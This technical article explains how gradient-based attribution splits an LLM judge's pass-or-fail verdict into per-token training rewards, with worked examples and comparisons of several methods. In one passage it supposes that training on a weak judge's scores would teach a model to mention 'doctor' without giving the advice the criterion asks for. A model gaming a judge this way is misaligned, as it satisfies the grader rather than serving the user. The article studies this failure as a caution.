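# Whether Attribution from a Judge Model's Pass-or-Fail Verdict Shows Which Words Made a Text Good or Bad

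## What it means to ask which words caused a judge's verdict

For several years, developers have used language models to grade text as well as write it. Researchers call a model that grades text a judge. The judge receives a text by a person or another model, along with one stated requirement, the criterion, and answers True if the text meets the criterion and False if it does not. Attribution is the attempt to trace that answer back to the text by scoring how much each word contributed. People first used these scores to inspect models. Since early 2026, the scores have also been used as word-by-word rewards in training, where mistakes in them change what the next model writes.

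### The judge and its verdict

Suppose a user has had a fever since yesterday and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot replies:

> A fever usually means that your body is fighting an infection. Rest, drink plenty of water and take paracetamol if you feel uncomfortable. If the fever lasts more than three days, see a doctor.

The criterion is that the reply tells the user to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. To get a verdict, a program pastes the question, the reply and the criterion into a fixed set of instructions, and the judge continues that text as any language model would. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned verdicts of this kind into word-by-word rewards. Its training prompt requires the judge to return a short record with a single field, true or false, and no other text. (Other judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, which makes it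 harder to trace the verdict back to words in the reply.) The prompt also warns that a criterion can describe a fault, such as being too wordy. A verdict of true means that the reply meets the criterion, so it counts against the reply when the criterion describes a fault.

The practice comes from schools, where teachers grade essays against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a criterion atomic when the evaluator must answer "whether" rather than "how much". The fever criterion is atomic, unlike "gives good medical advice". In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) chose yes-or-no criteria because human annotators can label them reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and much more subjective calibration.

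The stronger reason for the single bit lies in training. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution and reward the model when the two match. Medical advice has no answer key. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced the key with a checklist. If a prompt has *k* criteria, each with a weight *w<sub>j</sub>* and a verdict *c<sub>j</sub>* of 1 or 0, the reward for a reply is

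*r* = (Σ *w<sub>j</sub>* *c<sub>j</sub>*) / (Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*).

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7. Suppose the fever reply meets the essential criterion about the doctor and an important one about fluids, but fails another important one, asking about other symptoms. Its reward is 1.7/2.4, or about 0.71. Models trained this way did better than the untrained model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The best results came from a variant in which the judge saw all the criteria at once and gave a single overall rating. They were up to 31% above those from training on a plain 1-to-10 rating.

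In either variant, the reply receives one number, so the sentence that met the criterion about the doctor shares the credit with the sentence about infections, which didn't help meet it. Attribution is meant to divide the credit more sensibly.

How far the verdicts can be trusted depends heavily on the judge. Peng and colleagues compared 18 models with human labels on 2,458 yes-or-no checks, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7, about level with the human reference of 94.5, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.6. The low score matters here because Zhang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model in training as its own judge, and in some runs that model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the reports averaged about 7,100 tokens, and a small model may well judge a short medical reply more accurately. On HealthBench, *MeditronFO*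 (2026) compared a 31-billion-parameter judge with physicians over 29,511 judgements. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. So a mid-sized judge can agree with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves, although neither level of agreement was high here.

### The numbers behind the verdict

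A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Fever" may be one token and "paracetamol" several, and a full stop is usually a token too. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token. Its layers then combine these lists arithmetically, so that the numbers at the end of the prompt depend on everything before them.

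From the last position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. To turn logits into probabilities it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Only two logits matter much for a verdict, and the useful quantity is their difference, the verdict margin:

*m* = logit(True) − logit(False).

If the judge gives almost no probability to any other token, the probability of True is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>). That probability is 0.5 when the margin *m* is 0, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.998 when it is 6. Two replies can therefore get the same verdict by very different margins.

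The margin also makes tracing possible. The margin and the probabilities change smoothly when the embeddings change, so they have gradients, whereas a pass-or-fail bit can only flip or stay the same. The gradient of the margin with respect to the embedding of "doctor" is a list of numbers as long as the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the margin would rise if the corresponding number in the embedding increased slightly. *Grad2Reward* combines a gradient of this kind with the embedding to get one score per token.

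However, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word, and editing text changes those numbers in jumps. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" swaps one list of numbers for another, and the points in between don't correspond to any word.

### Three claims behind one highlight

Suppose an attribution gives its highest scores to "see a doctor" in the fever reply, and a program colours those words on a screen. Someone looking at the colours might believe any of three things:

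- (a) The attribution reports what moved the judge. The judge's margin really did depend on "see a doctor".
- (b) The judge was moved by what matters. It answered True because the reply gives the advice that the criterion asks for.
- (c) Changing those words would change the text's quality. Without them the reply would serve the user worse.

All three are probably true in this case, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can differ after a small edit. If the last sentence were "Any doctor will tell you that most fevers pass within three days," the reply would no longer advise seeing anyone. A weak judge might still answer True because it reacts to "doctor" and "three days" in the same sentence. Suppose the attribution highlights "doctor", and the verdict turns to False when someone swaps in "nurse" and runs the judge again. That is decent evidence for (a), that the attribution found the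 word the verdict depended on. But (b) is false, because the judge responded to a mention of a doctor and not to advice, so training on these scores would teach a model to mention doctors. (c) is also false, because the user is no worse off with "nurse" than with "doctor".

Claim (a) can also be the only one that is false. A judge might base its verdict on the right sentence while the attribution assigns most of the score to the full stops.

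The words in a text affect the judge, and separately they affect the person with the fever. The verdict measures the text but does not produce its quality, so explaining what changed the verdict does not yet explain what made the text good or bad. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this difference has practical consequences even for much simpler models. They computed attributions in two ways. The first credited only the inputs that a model uses, and the second spread credit over inputs that tend to vary together. The first was far more useful for loan applicants who wanted to lower the default risk that a lender's model assigned to them. The second was better for finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated response to a drug. An attribution that serves (a) well may therefore be unsuitable for (c).

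There is a good deal of evidence that (b) fails in practice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took HealthBench conversations and had a model write two replies to each, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. A judge that followed the content should have changed its verdict between the two, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the reply and reversed the criterion, the verdict flipped in 16.8% or 32.2% of cases, depending on which model had written the reply. These figures probably overstate the problem, since the judge was small, and so was the model that wrote the reversed texts, some of which may not have been true reversals. They still point to a difficulty for attribution, because a gradient method scores every word of the reply even when the verdict is the same whether the reply gives the advice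 or withholds it.

A correct verdict does not settle (b) either, because a judge can correctly report an error but name the wrong place. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions that human annotators had approved step by step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. When asked to find the bad step, three judges from 2025 reported an error in 88 to 94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 56 to 68%. They also reported errors in 40 to 55% of the unaltered solutions, so some of their correct reports were luck. The study tests only what judges can identify when asked, and a judge might react to the right step without being able to name it.

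The most telling evidence for (c) comes from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the reasons given by a judge and by clinicians in 8,725 cases where both found a medical reply incomplete. The judge named the clinicians' core concern in 24.6% of cases and something entirely different in 30.2%; in the rest, the reasons partly overlapped. In one case, about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was that the reply lacked a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked advice on when to stop and seek care. A system that rewrote the reply using the judge's reasons would add that advice but leave out the warning. The reasons were written explanations, not attributions, and another language model matched them, so the percentages are rough.

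Omissions raise a further problem for attribution in particular. If the last sentence of the fever reply were deleted, the verdict should be False because of the missing words. Attribution can only score the words that remain. It might give "paracetamol" a high score, and that might even be a fair account of how the judge computed its verdict, but rewriting "paracetamol" would not fix the reply.

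### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Claim (a) is about faithfulness. None of the three claims is about plausibility, though people often treat it as evidence for all of them.

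A ten-line program could produce a highlight that most people would accept by colouring every word the fever reply shares with the criterion: "fever", "lasts", "more than three days", "see a doctor". The program never runs the judge, so people's approval of the highlight is not evidence about what caused the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with an invented system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reasoned. A highlight on nothing but full stops would look absurd, but it would be faithful if full stops caused the judge's verdict.

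For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement, including human-made answer keys. An explanation also has to work when the model is wrong. If a judge wrongly answers False on the original fever reply, a faithful attribution should point to the words that misled it, which no physician would have marked.

A convincing highlight does not establish (c) either, because nobody has changed the reply and checked whether its quality changed. Replacing "three days" with "72 hours" would serve the user just as well, even though "three days" looks essential. People can also find an explanation convincing when the model is wrong, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which this happened with models' explanations of their own answers. Plausibility does have some bearing on (b), but only after someone has established (a) by other means.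 If the scores are known to track the judge, and they fall on the words a physician would pick, that is a reason to think the judge relied on the right words.

Establishing (a) means changing the text and running the judge again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as part of its definition, that a faithful attribution predict, within a stated tolerance, how intervening on the input changes the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that gradient-based scores describe an association relative to a chosen point of comparison, and support causal claims only under further assumptions, which authors seldom state. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad family of methods, a positive score need not mean that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero need not mean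 that the feature has no effect.

The choice of test also matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as still an open problem, because each test rests on its own assumptions and the conclusions vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful on every input, since an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and they call for degrees of faithfulness instead. For the fever reply, partly faithful scores might correctly identify the sentence whose removal moves the margin most, but not which of its words caused the change.

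## How a gradient turns the verdict into a score for each token

A judge gives one verdict on a reply that may be several hundred tokens long, but word-by-word training needs a number for each token. Two methods from 2024 had already addressed this problem for reward models, which are networks that learn from people's preferences to rate a whole text with one number. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) splits the rating using attention weights, which set how much information a layer of the network takes from each position. The method averages the weights in the last layer and gives each token that share of the rating. The weights are never negative, so even a word that lowered a good rating gets a share of it.

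*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) had the reward model rate the text after every token and credited each token with the change. These credits can be negative, and they add up to the rating of the full reply minus the rating of the prompt alone. But a token gets credit only for how the rating changed when it was added, so a word that matters because of a later sentence gets no credit for that effect. Grad2Reward instead works backwards from the verdict on the finished text.

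### The calculation, step by step

For one reply and one criterion, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. The judge gives its verdict. If the verdict is False, the calculation for this criterion ends there and the reply earns nothing for it.
2. If the verdict is True, the program takes the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that token. It then computes the gradient of this number with respect to the embedding *e<sub>t</sub>* of each token in the reply: *g<sub>t</sub>* = ∂ log *p*(True) / ∂*e<sub>t</sub>*. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all the tokens together.
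3. The program takes the inner product of each gradient with its embedding, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results: *b<sub>t</sub>* = *g<sub>t</sub>* · *e<sub>t</sub>*. This is the score called gradient × embedding.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1: *α<sub>t</sub>* = exp(*b<sub>t</sub>*/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*b<sub>k</sub>*/*τ*). The number *τ*, the temperature, controls how unequal the shares are.
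5. Each token receives its share of the reward *r* that the criterion carries: *r<sub>t</sub>* = *α<sub>t</sub>* × *r*.

Suppose the whole reply is "See a doctor.", which makes four tokens, and each embedding has two entries instead of thousands. With some invented numbers and a temperature of 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
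| See | (1, 2) | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 | 23% |
| a | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.0 | 9% |
| doctor | (2, 1) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 | 63% |
| . | (1, −1) | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.5 | 5% |

The score of "doctor" is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0. Softmax turns the four scores into shares by exponentiating them, which gives 2.72, 1, 7.39 and 0.61, and dividing each result by the total of 11.71.

The full stop has a negative score, so by this calculation it pushed the judge away from True. It still gets 5% of the reward for the True verdict, because softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, and so gives every token a positive share. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, but the shares don't show whether a word helped a little or hurt.

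The shares also depend on the scale of the scores. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the shares would lie between 22% and 29%, so every token would get nearly the same credit. With the original scores and the temperature lowered to 0.5, "doctor" would get 86%. Zhang and colleagues introduced the softmax because raw scores vary widely in scale, but it doesn't remove that variation. With a fixed temperature, the reward for one criterion may fall mostly on a single word while the reward for another is spread almost evenly, only because the second criterion's scores are smaller.

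### What the score estimates

The case for multiplying the gradient by the embedding comes from a Taylor expansion, the standard way of approximating a curved function by a straight one. Let *F* be the log-probability of True as a function of all the embeddings in the reply, with the question and the criterion held fixed. If each embedding moves by a small amount Δ*e<sub>t</sub>*, then

*F*(*e*<sub>1</sub> + Δ*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>T</sub>* + Δ*e<sub>T</sub>*) ≈ *F*(*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>T</sub>*) + Σ *g<sub>t</sub>* · Δ*e<sub>t</sub>*.

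Zhang and colleagues choose Δ*e<sub>t</sub>* = −*e<sub>t</sub>*, a move that takes every embedding to zero. Rearranging gives

*F*(*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>T</sub>*) − *F*(0, …, 0) ≈ Σ *g<sub>t</sub>* · *e<sub>t</sub>* = Σ *b<sub>t</sub>*.

Together, the scores estimate how much the reply raised the log-probability of True compared with a row of zeros. A token's "contribution", *b<sub>t</sub>*, is only an estimate of how far the log-probability would fall if that token's embedding alone were set to zero.

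The score of 2.0 for "doctor" means that removing the word would lower the log-probability by an estimated 2, which divides the probability by about 7.4. If the judge gave True a probability of 0.9, removing "doctor" would lower it to about 0.12. Removing the full stop would raise the log-probability by an estimated 0.5, which would take the probability from 0.9 to 1.48. This estimate must be wrong, because no probability can exceed 1. The Taylor formula assumes that the log-probability changes linearly as the embedding moves away from its value in the actual text, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing the whole embedding.

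Setting an embedding to zero also differs from deleting the word, because the position stays in the text, filled with a list of zeros that corresponds to no token. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other reference points are possible and say they chose zero for simplicity. Any other choice would change the scores, because each score compares the word with whatever replaces it.

### From one criterion to a training signal

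When a reply faces several criteria, Grad2Reward repeats the calculation for each one that the judge marks True and combines the results:

*r<sub>t</sub>* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* *α<sub>k,t</sub>* / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max(*w<sub>k</sub>*, 0),

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the number of points for criterion *k*. The sum on top covers only the criteria marked True, and the sum below covers all criteria worth positive points.

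Suppose the fever reply can earn 5 points for the advice about the doctor and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 2 if it is too wordy. The judge finds that the reply gives the advice, doesn't ask about other symptoms, and is too wordy. The tokens' scores then add up to 3/8, with 5/8 for the advice and −2/8 for the wordiness. The reply also misses out on 3/8 by not asking about other symptoms, but none of that loss is assigned to any particular word.

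So when a reply fails a requirement, Grad2Reward never traces the failure back to words. This hardly matters if the reply left something out, but a reply can also fail because of something it says. If the fever reply told the user to see a doctor after three weeks, the judge should answer False, and "weeks" is the word that most needs correcting. The program would compute no gradient for that verdict. It would compute one only if someone had written the fault itself as a criterion, such as "advises waiting too long before seeing a doctor", with negative points. Softmax would then give every token part of the penalty, again including tokens that pushed the judge away from True.

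Zhang and colleagues transform these rewards before training on them. They use a modified form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt and normally gives every token in an answer the same credit. In their version, each token's credit starts as its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens. They then subtract the average of these totals over all tokens in all the answers, and divide by the totals' standard deviation.

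If "See a doctor." earns a reward of 1, the totals for its four tokens are 1.00, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.05. "See" ranks above "doctor", although its own share was much smaller. This makes sense because an early word makes the later ones possible. But whenever the rewards are all positive, the totals can only fall from the start of a reply to the end, whatever the judge reacted to. And if the average total in the group were 0.5, the full stop's total would be well below it, so training would discourage the full stop despite its positive share.

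### Changing the formula

The simplest variant drops the embedding and uses only the length of the gradient, *b<sub>t</sub>* = ‖*g<sub>t</sub>*‖. Zhang and colleagues tried two such measures as alternatives, the sum of the absolute values of the entries and the Euclidean length. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that the Euclidean length gives the largest change in the output that a tiny nudge of fixed size to the embedding could cause, in any direction. It measures sensitivity but has no sign, so it can't separate words that supported the verdict from words that opposed it, and it doesn't compare the word's presence with its absence.

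P2T, short for Process-to-Token, keeps the comparison but changes the reference point. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the starting point is an exact definition. The influence of token *i* is the change in a score *R* when a null token, a neutral stand-in, takes its place:

*I<sub>i</sub>* = *R*(text) − *R*(text with token *i* replaced) ≈ (∂*R*/∂*e<sub>i</sub>*) · (*e<sub>i</sub>* − *e*<sub>null</sub>).

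The exact version would take one extra run of the model for every token, whereas the approximation takes one forward and one backward pass for all tokens together. If the null embedding were zero, the right-hand side would be gradient × embedding. Wu and colleagues instead use the embedding of a padding token, the filler that programs add to make texts equally long.

The score *R* comes from a process reward model, which rates each step of a piece of reasoning. P2T gives every token the full rating of its step, *R<sub>s</sub>*, plus an extra amount in proportion to its influence:

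reward of token *i* = *R<sub>s</sub>* + *η* *w<sub>i</sub>* *R<sub>s</sub>*, with *w<sub>i</sub>* = |*I<sub>i</sub>*| / Σ |*I<sub>j</sub>*| and *η* = 0.5.

Unlike Grad2Reward, P2T traces failures to words, because wrong steps have negative ratings. However, taking absolute values discards the sign of each word's influence. Suppose a step has a rating of −1 and one of its words has a fifth of the total influence. That word receives −1.1 whether it caused the error or kept the rating from being worse, while a word with no influence receives −1.0. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the sign, but it gave slightly worse results in training, possibly because positive and negative influences don't balance within a step.

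A still more recent method compares each token with the tokens that the writing model might have chosen in its place. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, first compute for every candidate token *b*

*C*(*b*) = (∂*R*/∂*e<sub>t</sub>*) · (*e<sub>b</sub>* − *ē*),

where *R* is a reward model's rating and *ē* is the average embedding of all the candidates, weighted by the probabilities that the writer gave them. The credit for the token *a* that the writer actually chose is then, up to a constant,

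*d<sub>t</sub>* = *p*(*a*) *C*(*a*) − Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *p*(*b*)<sup>2</sup> *C*(*b*).

This estimates how the rating would change if training made *a* slightly more likely. If the writer was certain of *a*, the average embedding equals the embedding of *a*, so the credit is zero. That makes sense for training, since there was no choice to reward, but a word the writer was certain to produce can still matter a great deal to a reader.

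When a reply scores below its group's average, the same method, unlike Grad2Reward, puts most of the penalty on the tokens with the lowest credit, those that are harmful according to the gradient. The other tokens still receive some of the penalty, because the weights again come from a softmax and are therefore all positive.

### Two methods without a judge

OAR-G and GRAIL use similar formulas, but they measure how strongly the tokens of the reasoning affect the writer's own final answer, not a judge's verdict. Both were built for mathematics.

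In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the costly version replaces each token with a padding token and measures how far the probabilities of the final answer shift. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The cheap version, OAR-G, adds a little random noise to all the embeddings and calculates the divergence *J* between the answer probabilities without and with the noise. The score is

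*I<sub>t</sub>* = |(∂*J*/∂*e<sub>t</sub>*) · *e<sub>t</sub>*|.

The program then takes log(1 + *I<sub>t</sub>*) and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1 within each answer. Even when the replacements ran in parallel, the version that uses replacements made training 4.2 times as slow per token as ordinary GRPO, while OAR-G made it 1.4 times as slow.

The method would fail without the noise. Liu and colleagues explain that the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, and the slope at a minimum is zero, so without noise every token would score zero. Noise moves the calculation off that minimum, but it also makes the scores depend partly on which random numbers the program drew.

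Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, avoid the noise by differentiating the loss *L*, the negative log-probability that the writer gives to its own final answer. They multiply the gradient and the embedding entry by entry, as in an inner product, but take the length of the resulting list instead of its sum:

*s<sub>t</sub>* = ‖(∂*L*/∂*e<sub>t</sub>*) ⊙ *e<sub>t</sub>*‖,

where ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. A few tokens had scores thousands of times larger than most of the others (Pala and colleagues write of several orders of magnitude), so the program takes logarithms before it standardises the scores. A token with an average log-score gets a weight of 1, each standard deviation above or below adds or subtracts 0.5, and no weight may go below 0.5 or above 5.

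Putting the gradients from "See a doctor." into each formula shows what the formulas alone change. (For P2T, the null embedding is (0.5, 0.5). In practice, each method would start from the gradient of a different output.)

| Formula | See | a | doctor | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Euclidean length of the gradient | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| P2T, absolute value | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.55 |
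| OAR-G | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| GRAIL, before the logarithm | 0.72 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 0.36 |

All five rank "doctor" first. The full stop ranks last with gradient × embedding but third with the other four, which drop the sign and so count its push against the verdict as importance. The score for "a" differs because its two products, 0.1 and −0.1, cancel in an inner product but not in GRAIL's length.

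A high score from OAR-G or GRAIL means that the final answer depended on the token, whether that answer was right or wrong. The program uses the answer's correctness only afterwards, when it multiplies the weights by the credit for the whole answer. Evidence about these two methods is therefore relevant to how well gradients track influence inside a language model, but it reveals little about whether a judge's verdict can be divided among words.

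### Adding up the gradient along a path

All these formulas measure the slope at a single point, either the actual text or a slightly noisy copy of it. Integrated gradients, an older method, measures it at many points on the way from a reference input to the text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates why this helps, using a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and gradient × input gives *x* no credit, even though moving *x* from 0 to 2 caused the whole rise.

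With zero as the reference, the score for token *t* is

IG<sub>*t*</sub> = *e<sub>t</sub>* · ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂*F*/∂*e<sub>t</sub>* at *αE*] d*α*,

where *E* stands for all the embeddings in the text and *α* scales them up together from zero to their full size. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is correct.

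In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With one point, at the text itself, the formula becomes gradient × embedding, so Grad2Reward's score is a one-step version of integrated gradients.

The main attraction is a property called completeness. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the reference:

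Σ IG<sub>*t*</sub> = *F*(text) − *F*(reference).

Completeness holds only approximately for gradient × embedding, and the approximation may be poor. For integrated gradients, completeness also provides a check that takes little computation. Anyone can run the model on the text and on the reference, compare the difference in output with the sum of the scores, and add more points if the two disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each point needs its own gradient calculation, and training may involve many thousands of replies, so Pala and colleagues ruled out integrated gradients for GRAIL because it would take too much computation.

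But completeness fixes only the total, which can be divided among the inputs in many ways. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs. If the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point along the path. Another well-known method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input half. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. A judge that answers True only when a reply contains both "see" and "doctor" would raise the same difficulty, since neither word has any effect without the other.

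## Where the scores misstate what a word did to the verdict

A gradient only estimates what a word contributed, and the estimate can be badly wrong even for a judge simple enough to work out by hand. Most of the examples below use invented judges of that kind, so the estimates can be checked against the judges' true behaviour.

### Confident verdicts

Suppose that the reply is again "See a doctor." and that the judge's margin is a plain sum, to which "doctor" contributes 3, "see" 1, "a" nothing and the full stop −1. A program that applied gradient × embedding to the margin would recover these numbers exactly. Grad2Reward applies it to the logarithm of the probability of True. With only two possible answers, log *p* = −log(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), and the slope of this function with respect to the margin is 1 − *p*. Therefore

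∂ log *p*(True)/∂*e<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *p*) × ∂*m*/∂*e<sub>t</sub>*.

All the scores shrink by the same factor, which approaches zero as the judge becomes sure of True. When *p* is 0.5, the score of "doctor" is 1.5. When *p* is 0.99, it is 0.03. Softmax then turns small scores into nearly equal shares. At a temperature of 1, the four tokens get the following:

| Probability of True | doctor (3) | see (1) | a (0) | full stop (−1) |
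|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 26% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, the full stop gets almost the same reward as "doctor", although the full stop worked against the verdict. Each token's credit in training also includes the rewards of all later tokens, so when the shares are equal, credit depends almost entirely on position, and early words get the most.

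The case in the top row can occur because Zhang and colleagues define the verdict as a random draw from the judge's probabilities. A judge that gives True a probability of 0.1 will occasionally answer True. Credit is therefore most concentrated on a few words when the verdict is most likely to be wrong according to the judge's own probabilities.

A longer text flattens the scores further. If "doctor" contributes 3 to the margin and 199 other tokens contribute nothing, "doctor" gets 2.2% of the reward at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.99 it gets 0.5%, the same as every other token.

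A lower temperature that suits one verdict may not suit another. At *p* = 0.99, a temperature of 0.01 would give "doctor" 83%, but at *p* = 0.5 it would give the word nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the temperature they used, so it's hard to tell how flat their rewards were.

The raw scores are also too small, apart from any effect of softmax. At *p* = 0.99 the margin is about 4.6. Removing "doctor", which contributes 3, lowers the margin to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83. The log-probability therefore falls by 0.17, almost six times the estimated 0.03. The margin is linear in this example, so the whole error comes from converting logits into probabilities.

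Some other methods avoid the flattening because a factor common to all tokens cancels out of their formulas. Wu and colleagues divide each influence by the total for the step. Pala and colleagues take logarithms, which turns the common factor into a common added term, and then subtract the average, which removes that term.

### Attributing the margin instead

Differentiating the margin itself removes the factor 1 − *p* and gives the scores the same meaning for both verdicts, with positive scores favouring True and negative ones favouring False. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as an instruction to answer with one of the two words, cancels out of the margin. It also cancels out of the log-probability, but not out of the logit for True alone. However, earlier layers can make the margin itself level off as a word's embedding grows, and changing the target doesn't fix that.

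Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this kind of target on real mistakes. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and multi-step work with software tools. For each failure, they looked for the model's first wrong token and an alternative that would have led back towards a correct answer. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the words that came before.

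Such pairs were hard to find because often no alternative token corrected the answer, even after four language models had proposed the first wrong token and people had checked the proposals. Only 17% to 41% of the failures on each test were usable. Tan and colleagues also required the logits to differ by more than 1, because a model's number format can shift the difference by about 0.5. A judge's verdict avoids most of the difficulty of finding pairs, since True and False are fixed in advance. The threshold still seems sensible, because a difference of 0.3 might change sign on different hardware.

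Their main method was AttnLRP, which resembles gradient × embedding but uses special rules in the backward pass to handle the strongly nonlinear parts of the network. On three of the four tests, the scores on the input words alone revealed a recognisable cause in most of the usable cases. Most often, the model had given too little weight to a word that mattered. In one case, the user had forbidden commas, but the smallest model gave the word "commas" hardly any weight against writing one. In mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the inner layers. One model had to continue "(1.0175)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1.4" with a digit and chose 0 instead of 1. No word in the problem explains this, because the mistake is in the arithmetic.

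"Explained" here means that two people looked at the highlighted words and found a cause in them, so the figure measures plausibility more than faithfulness. At first they agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the test. After discussing their categories, they agreed in 88% of a further set.

A smaller experiment by Tan and colleagues tests faithfulness more directly. In 60 failures, they masked the highest-scoring words one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 words on average with AttnLRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient, which also failed altogether in a few cases. Both methods started from the same difference in logits and still performed this differently, so the choice of target is only part of the problem. The experiment did not include gradient × embedding or any judge, so it doesn't show where Grad2Reward's scores would fall between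 the two.

Tan and colleagues also checked how much the scores depend on the alternative token. They tried three other pairs of tokens in each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring words stayed the same. This is fairly reassuring for a judge, whose answer could be compared with "Unclear" as well as with "False", but a quarter of the top words changed.

### The choice of null token

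Even when the margin is attributed, a word's score depends on what the word is compared with. In the worked example of the previous section, the full stop had the embedding (1, −1) and the gradient (−0.2, 0.3). Compared with a row of zeros, it scored −0.5, which suggested that it opposed the verdict. Compared with a null token whose embedding was (1, −3), it would score −0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which would suggest that it supported the verdict. Both calculations are correct, because the gradient implies that the full stop is worse for the verdict than zeros would be and better than the null token would be.

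A row of zeros looks neutral, but it is an input that the judge never saw in training, and nobody knows in advance how a network will respond to it. Wu and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with P2T, changed only the null token, and measured the average accuracy on seven sets of problems:

| Null token | Accuracy after training (%) |
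|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Zeros | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3 |

Giving every token the rating of its step, with no attribution, led to 50.6. Using zeros improved on that by less than one point, and using the end-of-turn token did slightly worse.

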